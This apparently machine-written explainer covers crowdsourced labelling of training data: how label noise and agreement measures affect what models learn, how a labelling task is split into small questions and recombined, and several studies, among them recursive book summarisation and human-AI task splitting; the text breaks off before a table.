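# Crowdsourced labelling of training data: splitting the task into small questions, and what models learn from the way labels are collected

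## How a human label becomes part of a trained model

Crowdsourced labelling means paying many people, most without special training, to give short answers about pieces of data so that a machine-learning model can learn from the answers. Each piece of data, such as a tweet, an X-ray, a headline or a chatbot's reply, is an *item*. The answer is a *label*, the person who gives it is a *labeller* ("annotator" or "rater" in much of the literature), and whoever designs the questions and pays for the answers is the *requester*. Classifiers, which are programs that sort text or images into categories, learn from such labels. Developers also train chat assistants on people's ratings of the assistants' replies.

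Requesters often cannot ask labellers directly for the judgement they need. A company that wants to know whether a message breaks its rules may have a policy several pages long, and a labeller who earns a few cents per answer has no time to study it. So the requester splits the judgement into small questions and combines the answers into a verdict. How the requester splits the questions and combines the answers affects what the model learns, and more data does not always remove that effect.

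### From a click to a weight

In a hypothetical project, a requester wants a filter for threatening messages. A labeller sees a message, the question "Does the writer threaten to hurt someone?" and buttons for "yes" and "no". She clicks "yes", and the platform stores her answer with ID numbers for her and the message. Usually several people judge the same message and the requester merges their answers, most simply by majority vote. The training program receives only the text and the merged answer, coded as 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no".

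Suppose the model is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds in use. It has one adjustable number, called a weight, for every word. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. For this message the sum is −0.85, which corresponds to a 30% probability of "yes". The label is 1, meaning "yes", so the prediction is too low by 0.70. The training program multiplies that difference by a small step size, say 0.1, and adds the result, 0.07, to the weight of each of the ten words. The sum rises to −0.15 and the probability to 46%. If the labeller had clicked "no", each weight would have dropped by 0.03 and the probability would have fallen to 24%. A large neural network has far more weights and a more complicated rule for adjusting them, but training one as a classifier normally also starts by subtracting the prediction from the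 label.

The subtraction uses the labeller's click, not whether the message really was a threat, because the dataset has no column for that. Over many messages, the model therefore moves towards the labellers' habits. If 70% of answers to a certain kind of message are "yes", the prediction that minimises the usual training penalty is 0.7, whatever the truth about those messages. The trained classifier estimates how labellers answer, and so it estimates the truth only as far as their answers track it.

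### Why requesters turned to non-experts

Language researchers in the 1990s and early 2000s relied on expert labellers, who were slow and expensive, while demand for training data kept growing. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested a cheaper source, Amazon Mechanical Turk. On this online market, a requester posts short forms, called Human Intelligence Tasks or HITs, and account holders fill them in for small payments. The researchers chose five tasks that already had expert labels and bought ten answers per item, getting 21,690 labels for $25.82.

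| Task | What labellers did | Ten non-experts, pooled | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in headlines | Rated 100 headlines for six emotions and overall tone | Correlation of 0.69 with experts | 0.60 for a single expert |
| Word similarity | Rated 30 word pairs from 0 to 10 | Correlation of 0.952 with earlier ratings | 0.958 in a previous study |
| Entailment | Judged whether one sentence follows from another | 89.7% correct | Experts agreed on 91–96% |
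| Order of events | Chose which of two events came first | 94% correct | No expert figure |
| Meaning of "president" | Picked one of three senses | 99.4% correct | 98% for the best software |

Individual non-experts were clearly worse than the experts, but the mean of four non-experts' emotion ratings agreed with the experts as well as one more expert did, on average. The number of non-experts needed varied widely by emotion. Two were enough for anger and nine for surprise, but even ten were too few for fear.

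Snow and colleagues also trained a small emotion classifier on the labels. For five of the seven ratings, training on a single non-expert label per headline produced a better classifier than training on one expert's labels. They guessed that an expert's labels all carry one person's bias, whereas a set of crowd labels mixes the biases of several people. This is plausible, but all the classifiers were weak (correlations between 0.06 and 0.25 with the experts' ratings), so this part of the paper deserves less weight than the table.

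The researchers had also chosen tasks that they expected non-experts to manage, and they simplified at least one of them, reducing the fourteen time relations in the expert version of the event task to "before" and "after". Later results depend heavily on the task. *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014) had fifteen workers mark the names of diseases in each of 589 documents, which took nine days in total. The mentions that at least six workers marked covered 88% of those in the expert version, and 86% of the marks kept were right. Crowd workers did much worse on poetry in *PO-EMO* (2020), which asked them which emotions a stanza stirs. The pooled answers of ten workers reached an agreement of 0.24 with experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the experts reached 0.70 among themselves.

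### Two datasets, each with a fifth of its labels wrong

The error rate that requesters like to quote is, by itself, a poor guide to what a model will learn. In the threat filter example, suppose that 1,000 messages include 500 threats and that two crowds each get 200 labels wrong.

The first crowd makes *random errors*: on any message, whatever it says, there is a 20% chance of the wrong click. Let *p* be the true probability that a message of a given kind is a threat. Labellers answer "yes" to 80% of the threats and to 20% of the rest, so the expected share of "yes" is

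0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*.

When *p* = 0.5, this is also 0.5. Any other value of *p* stays on the same side of 0.5, so a filter that flags messages scoring over 0.5 makes the same decisions as one trained on perfect labels. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) extends this result to *c* categories. If errors are spread evenly over the wrong categories, the best possible classifier keeps making the right choice until the error rate passes (*c* − 1)/*c*, which is 50% for two categories and 90% for ten.

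Random errors still do some harm. An obvious threat now scores 0.8 instead of 1, so a cautious requester who raises the cut-off to 0.9 gets a filter that flags nothing. Every score also sits closer to the threshold, at 60% of its former distance, so the model needs more examples to put each one on the correct side. With enough examples, a model can tolerate a great deal of random error. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled images of handwritten digits for each correctly labelled one. Only about 11 labels in every 101 were then right, against 10.1 from pure guessing, but the network still read over 90% of new digits correctly. With 10 random labels per correct one, it needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90%; with 50, it needed about 10,000. But the guarantee applies to the best possible classifier, and some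 methods fall short of it. According to *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018), linear discriminant analysis, an old and popular technique, usually fails to converge on the best rule even when errors are evenly spread, unless the two categories are equally common.

The second crowd makes *systematic errors*. It labels 800 messages correctly, but the other 200 are veiled threats ("I know which school your kids go to"), which every labeller reads as harmless and marks "no". The share of "yes" labels for these messages is 0, but the correct answer is 1. The model learns to classify veiled threats as harmless as firmly as it learns anything else, and another 100,000 labels from the same crowd would only reinforce the error.

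A requester who can only test the two models against held-out labels from their own crowds would choose the worse model. Suppose each model has perfectly learned the pattern in its crowd's labels. The first model is right about every message but matches only 80% of its crowd's labels, because the rest are misclicks. The second matches all of its crowd's labels but is wrong about a fifth of the messages.

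Real crowds fall between these extremes, and the outcome depends on whether the right answer remains the most common one for each kind of item. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) calls errors that meet this condition "class-preserving". If labellers mark wolves as "dog" more often than as "wolf", the condition fails for wolves.

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tested whether it matters which images are mislabelled, beyond how many. They paid Mechanical Turk workers three cents per ten images to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten categories. Individual labels were wrong about 18% of the time. A network trained on the original, correct labels classified 92.9% of new images correctly, and the same network trained on one set of workers' labels classified 85.0% correctly. The researchers then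 generated artificial errors with the same overall rate and the same confusions between categories (trucks were labelled as cars just as often), but placed them at random within each category. The network trained on those labels reached about 91%. Human errors, which are concentrated on misleading pictures, therefore lowered accuracy by about eight points, compared with about two for the randomly placed errors.

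The gap shrank to about one point on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 categories, and some training methods built for noisy labels closed it. But the relabelled CIFAR-100 also contains real cases of the wolf problem. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, workers chose one particular wrong category more often than the right one. A few of the "errors" are debatable. Workers shown a man holding a flatfish tended to answer "man", while the official label is "flatfish".

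To examine why labelling mistakes cluster, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a scheme from survey research that treats a response as a measurement with several sources of error: a hard item, a labeller's lasting habit or gap in knowledge, and momentary tiredness or distraction. They applied it to 500 pairs of sentences for which four labellers had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. Differences between items explained more of the error than differences between labellers did, and ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a wrong label. That last figure is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers identified ambiguous items partly from the pattern of the labels. They also counted a label as wrong when it departed from the consensus, so a mistake that all four labellers shared would have counted as correct.

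A requester generally cannot tell from the labels which kind of error they contain. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that in most classification problems noisy labels alone are not enough to determine the best decision rule. The requester also needs some information about the errors from another source.

### Agreement, and why it is not accuracy

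In practice requesters often look to agreement, meaning how often labellers give the same answer to the same item. Raw agreement flatters easy tasks, since two people who click at random will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa (κ), the usual measure for two labellers, takes out the matches that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Say two labellers judge the same 100 messages.

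| | Second labeller: yes | Second labeller: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labeller: yes | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| First labeller: no | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 85 messages, so observed agreement is 0.85. To calculate chance agreement, suppose each kept the same proportion of "yes" answers but gave them without regard to the message. Both would say "yes" with probability 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 and both "no" with probability 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525, for a chance agreement of 0.60. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625. By a common rule of thumb, repeated in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong.

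Krippendorff's alpha (α) also measures agreement beyond chance, and it works with any number of labellers and with missing answers. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement. When the labels are plain categories and nobody has skipped an item, the two measures give nearly the same value. On this table, alpha is 0.626.

Both measures can be low despite high agreement when one answer dominates. Suppose threats are rare, and the two labellers agree on 90 harmless messages and 2 threats but disagree on the other 8, with each labeller calling four of them threats. They now match on 92 messages instead of 85, but chance alone would give about 89, so kappa drops to 0.29. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to alpha for this reason. Many dataset papers give a kappa without saying how lopsided their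 categories are, as *Counting on Consensus* (2026) notes in its guide to these measures.

A more serious problem is that neither formula takes the correct answer into account. If ten of the messages that both labellers marked "no" were veiled threats, kappa would still be 0.625. Two labellers from the first crowd described earlier, each wrong at random a fifth of the time, are both right on 64% of messages and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. Half the messages are threats, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.36. Two labellers from the second crowd never disagree, so their kappa is 1. A requester who followed the rule of thumb would discard the first crowd's labels, which train a sound filter, and keep the second crowd's, which teach a model to let veiled threats through.

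Experts also make labelling mistakes. In Snow and colleagues' experiment, the pooled crowd label for the word "president" differed from the expert label on one passage out of 177, where nine of the ten labellers had voted against the expert. Nine people can share a misreading, so the vote alone could not show which label was right. But the passage began "The Egyptian president said he would visit Libya today", and the expert label was the one for the head of a company, so the expert label was wrong.

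## Ways to split a labelling task into small questions

A requester can split a judgement by label, asking about one category at a time, or by item, showing the labeller one sentence or one object at a time. A requester can also split the work into stages, so that some labellers find things and others check them, or so that everyone answers a broad question first and detailed questions follow only if the answer is "yes". Large projects mix these methods. The choice affects cost, because a labeller has to look at the item again for each new screen of questions. It also affects quality, because people answer a question differently depending on what else is on the screen.

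### One question per label

*Interface Design for Crowdsourcing Hierarchical Multi-Label Text Annotations* (Stureborg, Dhingra and Yang, 2023) collected labels for passages from anti-vaccination websites. The labels are 5 broad concerns, such as "health risks" and "untrustworthy actors", and 19 detailed ones beneath them, such as "harmful ingredients" and "profit motives". A passage can raise several concerns or none.

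A labeller who answers only one simple question, such as "Does this passage claim that vaccines contain harmful ingredients?", has only one definition to remember. But a full set of labels takes 24 such questions, and if a different person answers each one, 24 people have to read every passage. At ten cents a reading, 10,000 passages would cost $24,000. Working out the broad labels from the detailed ones would still leave 19 readings per passage. Stureborg and colleagues left the one-question design out of their experiment because it cost too much, so nobody knows whether it would have produced better labels for their passages.

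The design suits pictures better, since people can take them in at a glance, and projects where only one label per item is in doubt. ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million pictures, met both conditions. Its builders searched the web for pictures of, say, a folding chair and then asked Mechanical Turk workers which results really showed one. Each picture already had a proposed label from the search, so they didn't need to ask about the thousands of other categories.

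### One part of the item at a time

Groen, Dalpiaz and colleagues (2025), in *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback*, wanted to sort complaints in app reviews by the kind of fault, such as "stability" for crashes and "performance" for slowness. Workers on the platform Figure Eight first judged 1,000 whole reviews as helpful or useless to a developer. Software then split the helpful reviews into sentences, which workers judged separately. One review, from a user whose app kept closing and lagging, became four items. In their answer key, the researchers labelled two as stability, one as performance, and the last, which says only that the app used to be good, as useless.

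The majority answer from three workers matched the answer key on 88% of whole reviews and 86% of sentences. The 86% excludes about half the sentences, which the researchers had to discard because of stray text in the data.

Splitting an item also removes context. One reviewer, after complaining about an app's settings, added "I have the same problem with office lens." A developer can't learn anything from this sentence alone. The answer key marks it as useless, under a rule that applies to every sentence that depends on the ones around it. A requester could keep the context by showing the whole review with one sentence marked, but then the labeller has more to read.

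### Find first, verify later

When a task has no fixed list of answers, such as correcting a text, marking every relevant phrase or drawing round every object, labellers decide for themselves how much to do. Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) met this problem when they built *Soylent*, an add-on for Microsoft Word that sends passages to Mechanical Turk workers for shortening or proofreading. By their rule of thumb, about 30% of the results from open-ended tasks are poor. One worker, given a school essay full of mistakes, inserted a single character. Another, asked to reword a phrase, replaced the word "dominant" with ten synonyms in a row.

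Their remedy, Find-Fix-Verify, divides the work among three groups:

1. Find: several workers read the paragraph and mark places that need attention. Agreement between workers who have not seen each other's marks decides which places go forward.
2. Fix: other workers propose a new version of a marked place.
3. Verify: a third group votes on the proposals and removes the bad ones.

A lazy worker in the second group can't just fix the easiest mistake in the paragraph, because other people have already chosen the place. An over-eager worker can still propose ten synonyms, but the voters can reject them.

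The sequence Soylent used for editing text also works for labelling where objects are in a picture. Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, used a version of it to collect outlines of everyday objects in more than 300,000 photographs. They had 91 kinds of object, and asking a yes-or-no question about each kind for every photograph would have cost far too much. Instead, labellers went through 11 groups, such as animals and vehicles. For each group they could see in the photograph, they dragged an icon for the particular kind of object onto one example of it. Other labellers then put a cross on every further example of that kind. For each marked object, one labeller who had passed a training exercise for that kind drew an outline. Other labellers checked the outlines, and poor ones were redrawn.

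Eight people did each of the first two steps, and Lin and colleagues counted a kind of object as present if any of the eight reported it. This rule lets in false reports, but later labellers can dismiss those quickly, whereas they wouldn't look for an object that all eight had missed.

### Broad category before detail

COCO's first step, with its 11 groups, is an example of asking about broad categories first. For the vaccine passages, labellers would answer the 5 broad questions and see the detailed questions under each one only if they answered "yes" to it. The 19 detailed labels average 3.8 per broad label, so a passage with *b* broad labels needs about 5 + 3.8*b* questions. With *b* = 1.2, that is about 9.6 questions instead of 24.

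However, the cost depends more on how many times people read a passage than on how many questions they answer, because one person can answer several questions after a single reading. The table uses the same rate of ten cents per reading.

| Design | Questions per passage | Readings per passage | Cost of 10,000 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every label separately | 24 | 24 | $24,000 |
| Broad first, every question separately | 9.6 | 9.6 | $9,600 |
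| Broad first, related questions on one screen | 9.6 | 2.2 | $2,200 |
| All labels on one screen | 24 | 1 | $1,000 |

Skipping detailed questions saves a lot, but putting related questions on one screen saves more. In the third row, one person answers all five broad questions, and an average of 1.2 more people each answer the detailed questions about one broad concern. Stureborg and colleagues estimate that asking about each label separately costs 8.8 times as much as this design. The table implies a similar ratio, 8.6, if the requester asks only the 19 detailed questions.

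The saving also depends on most answers being "no". If all five broad concerns applied to every passage, the staged design would need 24 questions again. The design also depends on labellers getting the broad questions right, since after a wrong "no" the passage loses the broad label and the detailed questions are never asked.

### Six designs for the same labels

Stureborg and colleagues tested six designs on 200 passages, collecting three full sets of answers for each design and over 18,000 annotations in all. They spent the same amount on every design, so a labeller who handled all the labels earned about 22 cents per passage, while five labellers who shared them earned about 4 cents each. Three of the researchers wrote the answer key together after initially disagreeing on 45% of the passages.

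Accuracy in the everyday sense would be a poor score here. Only about 3% of the detailed labels apply to a typical passage, so someone who never ticked anything would be right 97% of the time. Stureborg and colleagues used the F1 score instead, which combines two quantities. *Precision* is the share of a labeller's ticks that are correct. *Recall* is the share of the correct labels that the labeller ticked. Then

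F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose 10 passages out of 100 mention profit motives, and a labeller ticks "profit motives" for 12 passages, 6 of them correctly. Precision is 6/12 = 0.50, recall is 6/10 = 0.60 and F1 is 0.55. A labeller who ticks nothing has a recall of 0, even though 90 of the 100 blanks are correct.

| Design | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad labels first, then the related detailed labels after a "yes" | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
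| All labels on one screen, details listed under broad labels | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Detailed labels in five related groups, one group at a time | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| One broad label and its details at a time | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| All detailed labels in one flat list | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Detailed labels in five random groups, one group at a time | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.34 |

(The researchers scored each label separately and then took the average, so the F1 in a row does not follow from the precision and recall beside it.)

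The comparison between related and random groups is the most convincing, because both designs split the 19 detailed labels into five groups, paid the same, and showed labellers all the passages. Related groups scored 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.55) and random groups scored 0.34 (0.29 to 0.43). Stureborg and colleagues suggest that labellers better understand the distinction between "poor quality" research and "lacking quantity" when they see the two listed together. If so, splitting a list of labels to shorten it can do more harm than good unless labels that people might confuse stay together.

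Labellers also ticked more labels when the lists were shorter. They chose 0.9 labels per passage when all the labels were on one screen, and 1.5 across the designs that divided the labels. The short lists therefore had higher recall and mostly lower precision. This may be because people feel they ought to tick something on each screen, which would lead to more ticks over five screens than on one.

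The staged design's 0.56 is the top score in the table, but it is less impressive than it looks. Judging by the scores for single labels, the researchers scored its detailed labels only on passages that had already received a "yes" to the matching broad question. Its labellers found on average just 47% of the broad labels, and the concerns they missed do not seem to count against the detailed scores. Stureborg and colleagues argue that removing irrelevant passages helps people to judge the rest, since precision rose by about seven points on otherwise identical screens. But precision tends to rise anyway when a larger share of the options on the screen is correct, and here that share rose from 3% to 13%.

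Merging the three answers per passage by majority vote improved the results of every design and narrowed the differences between them. The best F1 was then 0.70, for the single screen with details listed under broad labels. This design is also one of the two cheapest in the earlier table, so it looks like the obvious choice for a requester who plans to merge answers. Its layout seemed to help most with difficult labels. It scored the same as the flat list (0.58) on labels the researchers had agreed about at once, but led by 0.40 on those they had settled only after discussion. However, only seven people produced all the labels for that screen and only ten produced those for the flat list, so a few careful individuals could account for much of this difference. The researchers also ran the six designs one after another, each with new workers, instead of assigning workers at random from one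 pool.

The design matters more when a requester wants each individual answer, for instance to measure how opinions differ, because they then can't remove mistakes by taking a vote.

### What the app-review percentages measure

Groen and colleagues also tested whether a classification works better in two steps than in one, and their headline figures are easy to misread. They report 63% and 72% accuracy for the two steps, against 55% when labellers chose among all the categories at once. The three percentages belong to different tasks:

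- 63% is the first step. Labellers sorted 571 sentences into five categories, one of which, "quality", merged compatibility, user-friendliness and security.
- 72% is the second step, on 200 sentences that had come out of the first step as "quality". Labellers had four options, the three merged categories and "other".
- 55% is the single step, with seven options for the same 571 sentences.

Part of the difference between 63% and 55% comes from an easier question, because labellers in the first step did not have to tell a security complaint from a usability complaint. The 72% covers only a selection of the sentences. A fair comparison is between the final categories after both steps and those from the single step. Groen and colleagues also calculate this, leaving out requests for new features, and the two-step version does better, with 64% against 53%.

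Much of that gain seems to involve the word "performance". In the single step, labellers put 48 complaints about user-friendliness and 41 sentences with no relevant content under "performance", but only 33 sentences that belonged there. To an engineer the word means speed and use of resources, but to most people it can mean how well the app works in general. In the two-step version, labellers could put vague complaints under "quality" instead, and 57% of the "performance" labels were correct, compared with 24% in the single step. Renaming the category might have achieved some of the same improvement without the extra step.

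The whole project, including the judgements of whole reviews, recruited 711 people, of whom 555 passed the checks and contributed labels. Fewer took part in the comparison between the two versions of the task. In the two-step version, 145 people started the first step and 62 the second, while 146 started the single-step version. The researchers ran the first step in June 2019 and both the second step and the single-step version in December, so a change in the pool of workers could also have affected the result.

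The extra step added only $7.08 to a bill of about $425, mainly because labellers earned two cents per answer in the first of the two steps but three cents in the single-step version. At three cents throughout, the two-step version would have cost about $66 more.

### Time and mistakes

Stureborg and colleagues fixed the budget, and Groen and colleagues had different people answer different questions, so neither experiment shows whether small pieces make the work faster or slower. In *Break It Down*, Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015) compared whole and divided versions of three tasks: arithmetic, sorting and transcription. The divided versions took longer in total, but people made fewer mistakes and seemed to cope better with interruptions. None of the three is a labelling task, and sums and transcripts have right answers, which questions about vaccine concerns often lack. Still, one would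 expect work to take longer when people have to start afresh on each piece, and a requester who pays by the hour should budget for the extra time.

### Why it can help to settle the entities first

Some labelling tasks produce a structure instead of a tick. In coreference labelling, for example, a labeller marks every mention of a person in an article ("Maria Lopez", "the mayor", "she") and then groups the mentions that refer to the same person. Gandhi and Strubell (2026), in *Task Decomposition for Efficient Annotation*, propose a formula for deciding when to split such a task. They call the mental work that a task demands its *inferential load*, and they build it from four quantities:

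- *E*, the number of new entities to find (they call these "centers", after a linguistic theory about how attention moves through a text);
- *O*, the number of possible answers;
- *I*, the number of units of text to read;
- *M*, the number of categories or other options to keep in mind.

Each quantity has a weight *w*, which expresses how hard that kind of work is for a particular labeller, who here may be a person or a language model. The load of a divided task is the sum over its sub-tasks:

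load = Σ (*w*<sub>E</sub>*E* + *w*<sub>O</sub>*O* + *w*<sub>I</sub>*I* + *w*<sub>M</sub>*M*).

By their rule, the requester should split the task if this sum is no greater than the load of the undivided task.

Splitting a labelling task reduces the number of options labellers face, because the options for each sub-task are added instead of multiplied. Suppose an article has ten mentions of people, who turn out to be three individuals, and let *A* be the number of ways to mark mentions in the article. There are 9,330 ways to divide ten mentions into three groups, so a labeller who marks and groups them in one go has *A* × 9,330 options. If someone else has already marked the mentions, the next labeller can take them in order and link each one either to an earlier mention or to a new person. The first mention has one option, the second has two, and so on up to ten for the last, which makes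 55 in total. The split task therefore has *A* + 55 options.

These numbers exaggerate the benefit. The second labeller has fewer options to weigh at each step but can still end up with any of the same groupings. People reading an article also don't consider thousands of groupings, most of which are absurd, and Gandhi and Strubell acknowledge that their count does not separate reasonable answers from merely valid ones. They give no values for the weights, so a requester cannot calculate whether a given split is worthwhile. The formula is better read as an argument for finding the things first and then asking about each one.

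The evidence for this approach so far comes from two projects by the people who proposed it. In one, annotators marked mentions almost twice as fast as they did the full coreference task. But the full task also includes grouping the mentions, so the extra speed is a saving only if something cheaper, such as a model, does the grouping. In the other, annotators marked only the position and type of each technical term, and a model learned from 100 to 200 example sentences to find where each term begins and ends.

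A requester can also split a task too far. If an article has 20 names and the requester asks a separate yes-or-no question about each of five types for each name, labellers answer 100 questions, and the reading adds up as it did with 24 questions per vaccine passage. Gandhi and Strubell's formula accounts for this through *I* and *M*. But it has no term for categories that belong together, so under the formula, asking about a broad category before its details would only add work. It also can't explain why Stureborg and colleagues got much better results with related groups of labels than with random ones.

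### Who should do which part

Once a task is split up, different people or models can do different parts. Gandhi and Strubell describe a procedure for assigning these sub-tasks on a fixed budget. Experts first label a small sample, and the requester tests every available person and model on every sub-task against that sample. The requester then gives each sub-task to the cheapest person or model that reaches a minimum accuracy. Here is a made-up example of the accuracies and costs per article.

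| | Finding mentions | Grouping mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 95%, $2.00 | 94%, $2.00 |
| Crowd labellers | 88%, $0.30 | 81%, $0.30 |
| Language model | 76%, $0.02 | 87%, $0.02 |

If the requester sets a minimum quality of 85%, crowd labellers find the mentions and the model groups them, at a cost of 32 cents per article. Labelling 10,000 articles this way costs $3,200, compared with $40,000 for experts alone. Without splitting the task, the requester would have to use experts for all of it, because neither the crowd nor the model is good enough at both finding and grouping mentions.

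If the requester has only $2,000, the procedure includes the option of training a cheaper labeller. Crowd labellers might find the mentions in a first batch of articles, and a model trained on that batch would find them in the rest. Training also costs money, so the procedure compares the possible combinations and picks the one with the highest total accuracy that fits the budget. Gandhi and Strubell also advise using the strongest labeller to find the entities, because every later answer depends on them.

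They do not test the procedure, which generously assumes that a trained model is as accurate as whoever taught it. In the example, the model would be credited with 88% accuracy at finding mentions, though it scored 76% before training. The requester would have to test the model on the expert sample again after training before trusting it with the other articles.

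## Putting the pieces back together, and when splitting fails

Once people or models have answered the small questions, the requester has to turn the answers into one label. The simplest way is a fixed rule. A message might count as a threat if one labeller finds that it describes harm, another that it targets a real person and a third that the writer seems serious. A rule takes no extra work to apply, and when a verdict turns out wrong the requester can see which answer caused it. But if the writer was quoting a film and none of the questions covers quotations, the rule flags the message anyway.

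A further labeller can read the partial answers and decide, as the voters did in Soylent. If she notices that two answers contradict each other, she has to go back to the item to find out which is right, so the split saves less work. A language model can do the same job for less money, but it can also drop a correct answer or repeat a wrong one in fluent prose.

### How errors add up

Suppose the three questions about threats form a sequence, and a message moves on only after a "yes". Each labeller recognises 90% of real threats. After three stages, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 of the threats remain, so the filter loses 27% of them even though no labeller misses more than 10%. This assumes that the stages' errors are independent. If every stage tends to miss the same obscure threats, most of the loss happens at the first stage, and the filter can keep close to 90% of the threats.

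The staged design for vaccine passages loses labels in the same way. Multiplying the 47% recall at the broad stage by the 66% recall at the detailed stage gives an overall recall of roughly 31%.

A requester can make the first gate miss fewer threats by asking three people and passing any message that gets at least one "yes". All three overlook a threat with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, so the gate passes 99.9% of threats. But if each person also says "yes" to 5% of harmless messages, the gate passes 1 − 0.95³ = 14% of those too. The table shows what happens to 10,000 messages, 100 of them threats, with one labeller at each of the two later stages.

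| Rule at the first gate | Threats kept there | Harmless messages let through | Messages for the second stage | Threats left after all three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 90% | 5% | 585 | 73 |
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 0.7% | 169 | 79 |
| Any "yes" from three | 99.9% | 14.3% | 1,512 | 81 |

Passing on every message that gets at least one "yes" catches two more threats than a majority vote, but gives the second stage nine times as many messages to read. The extra reading can be worthwhile when a later labeller can dismiss a false report at a glance, as with the COCO photographs, but not when each message takes minutes.

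Adding labellers doesn't help with threats that everyone misreads. If each labeller misses 10% of the threats, 5% because nobody recognises them and 5% through random slips, more labellers can raise recall to only about 95%.

### Summarising a book from summaries of its parts

An early attempt to train a language model through a split task came from OpenAI. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, wanted people to teach GPT-3 to summarise novels. Reading a book took a labeller over 12 hours and writing the summary another hour, more than 50 times as long as one of the small tasks that replaced it. GPT-3 couldn't read a book in one go either, because it took in only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time, or about 1,500 words. So the researchers split the job:

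1. A program cut the book into about 200 passages of some 600 tokens each.
2. The model summarised each passage. It also had summaries of the preceding passages, as many as would fit.
3. The program joined 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarised the result. It repeated this on the new summaries until one was left, usually after three rounds of merging.

Labellers first wrote sample summaries for the model to imitate. Later they compared pairs of its summaries and picked the better one. A second model learned to predict their choices, and the summariser was then trained to write summaries that this second model scored highly. Under the guidelines, a good summary covered what was important, stuck to the source and made sense by itself. At higher levels, it also described larger themes instead of listing events.

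Labellers judged each summary against its "source", meaning the text the model had just received. For a summary of a passage, the source was the passage itself, but for higher-level summaries it was the model-written summaries below, not the book. A false statement in a lower summary therefore counted as true at every level above it.

Wu and colleagues tested the result on 40 popular books published in 2020, too late for GPT-3 to have seen them in training. Two labellers read each book in full, wrote a summary, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and over 15% got a 5. Human summaries also sometimes got these scores, but were clearly better on average. The model's whole-book summaries also scored lower than its work on any single step, as one would expect if errors build up from stage to stage.

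Some of the faults came from summarising parts without the whole. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The surrounding chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Wu and colleagues also point to clues in a mystery that matter only in hindsight, and to resentment that builds slowly through details too small to include in a chapter summary. More care at the lowest level would not fix these problems, because a summariser who sees only one passage cannot tell which details will matter.

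The human feedback also got worse higher up. Labellers agreed less when the summaries they judged from were less coherent. Training on every level of the book did no better than training only on the opening passages and their first merger, and the last model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers had no good explanation and could not rule out a bug.

They thought letting labellers consult the original text might have helped, but this would have complicated both the software and the labellers' task. Later work with language models supports the idea, at least for the merging step. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) found that summaries were generally more faithful when the model also received supporting passages from the source. In *BooookScore* (2023), which compared merging with updating one running summary,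 missing context and details were the most common fault of both methods. Merging produced fewer errors of every kind except inconsistencies.

A participant in an Alignment Forum discussion, *Summarizing books with human feedback recursive GPT 3*, suggested splitting the task by the model's questions instead. If the second chapter includes a character whom the summary of the first doesn't mention, the model should be able to ask who this is, and a model that has read the first chapter should answer. The split would then depend on what information the model needs rather than on where a program cut the text.

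Many current models can process a whole novel, so the procedure is now obsolete, but the problem remains for human labellers. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging* cites a cost of $200 to $250 per book for human annotation of summaries, with ten hours of work on top of the reading.

### Splitting questions between people and a model

In a more recent experiment, a model did both the splitting and the recombining. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, asked whether people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, could do better together than either alone. They collected 1,886 questions from nine existing sets and recruited participants on the platform Prolific, who were not chosen for expertise in the subjects. Excluding one set that was too easy for the model, GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, and the participants'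 majority vote was correct on 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

The researchers then tried two kinds of help on questions where people seemed most likely to be useful. They chose the 10% of each set that the model was least confident about, or 20% for one set of reasoning puzzles. This left 191 questions, 69 for tuning the system and 122 for the test.

In the first arm, GPT-5-mini broke each question into about nine subtasks on average, answered each one, and rated its confidence from 0 to 1. Subtasks rated below 0.8, about 20% of the total, went to the participants, who could also override the other answers. GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into a final one. In the second arm, participants saw the whole question with the model's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each.

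The table counts correct answers. Where people took part, it uses the majority of up to three responses.

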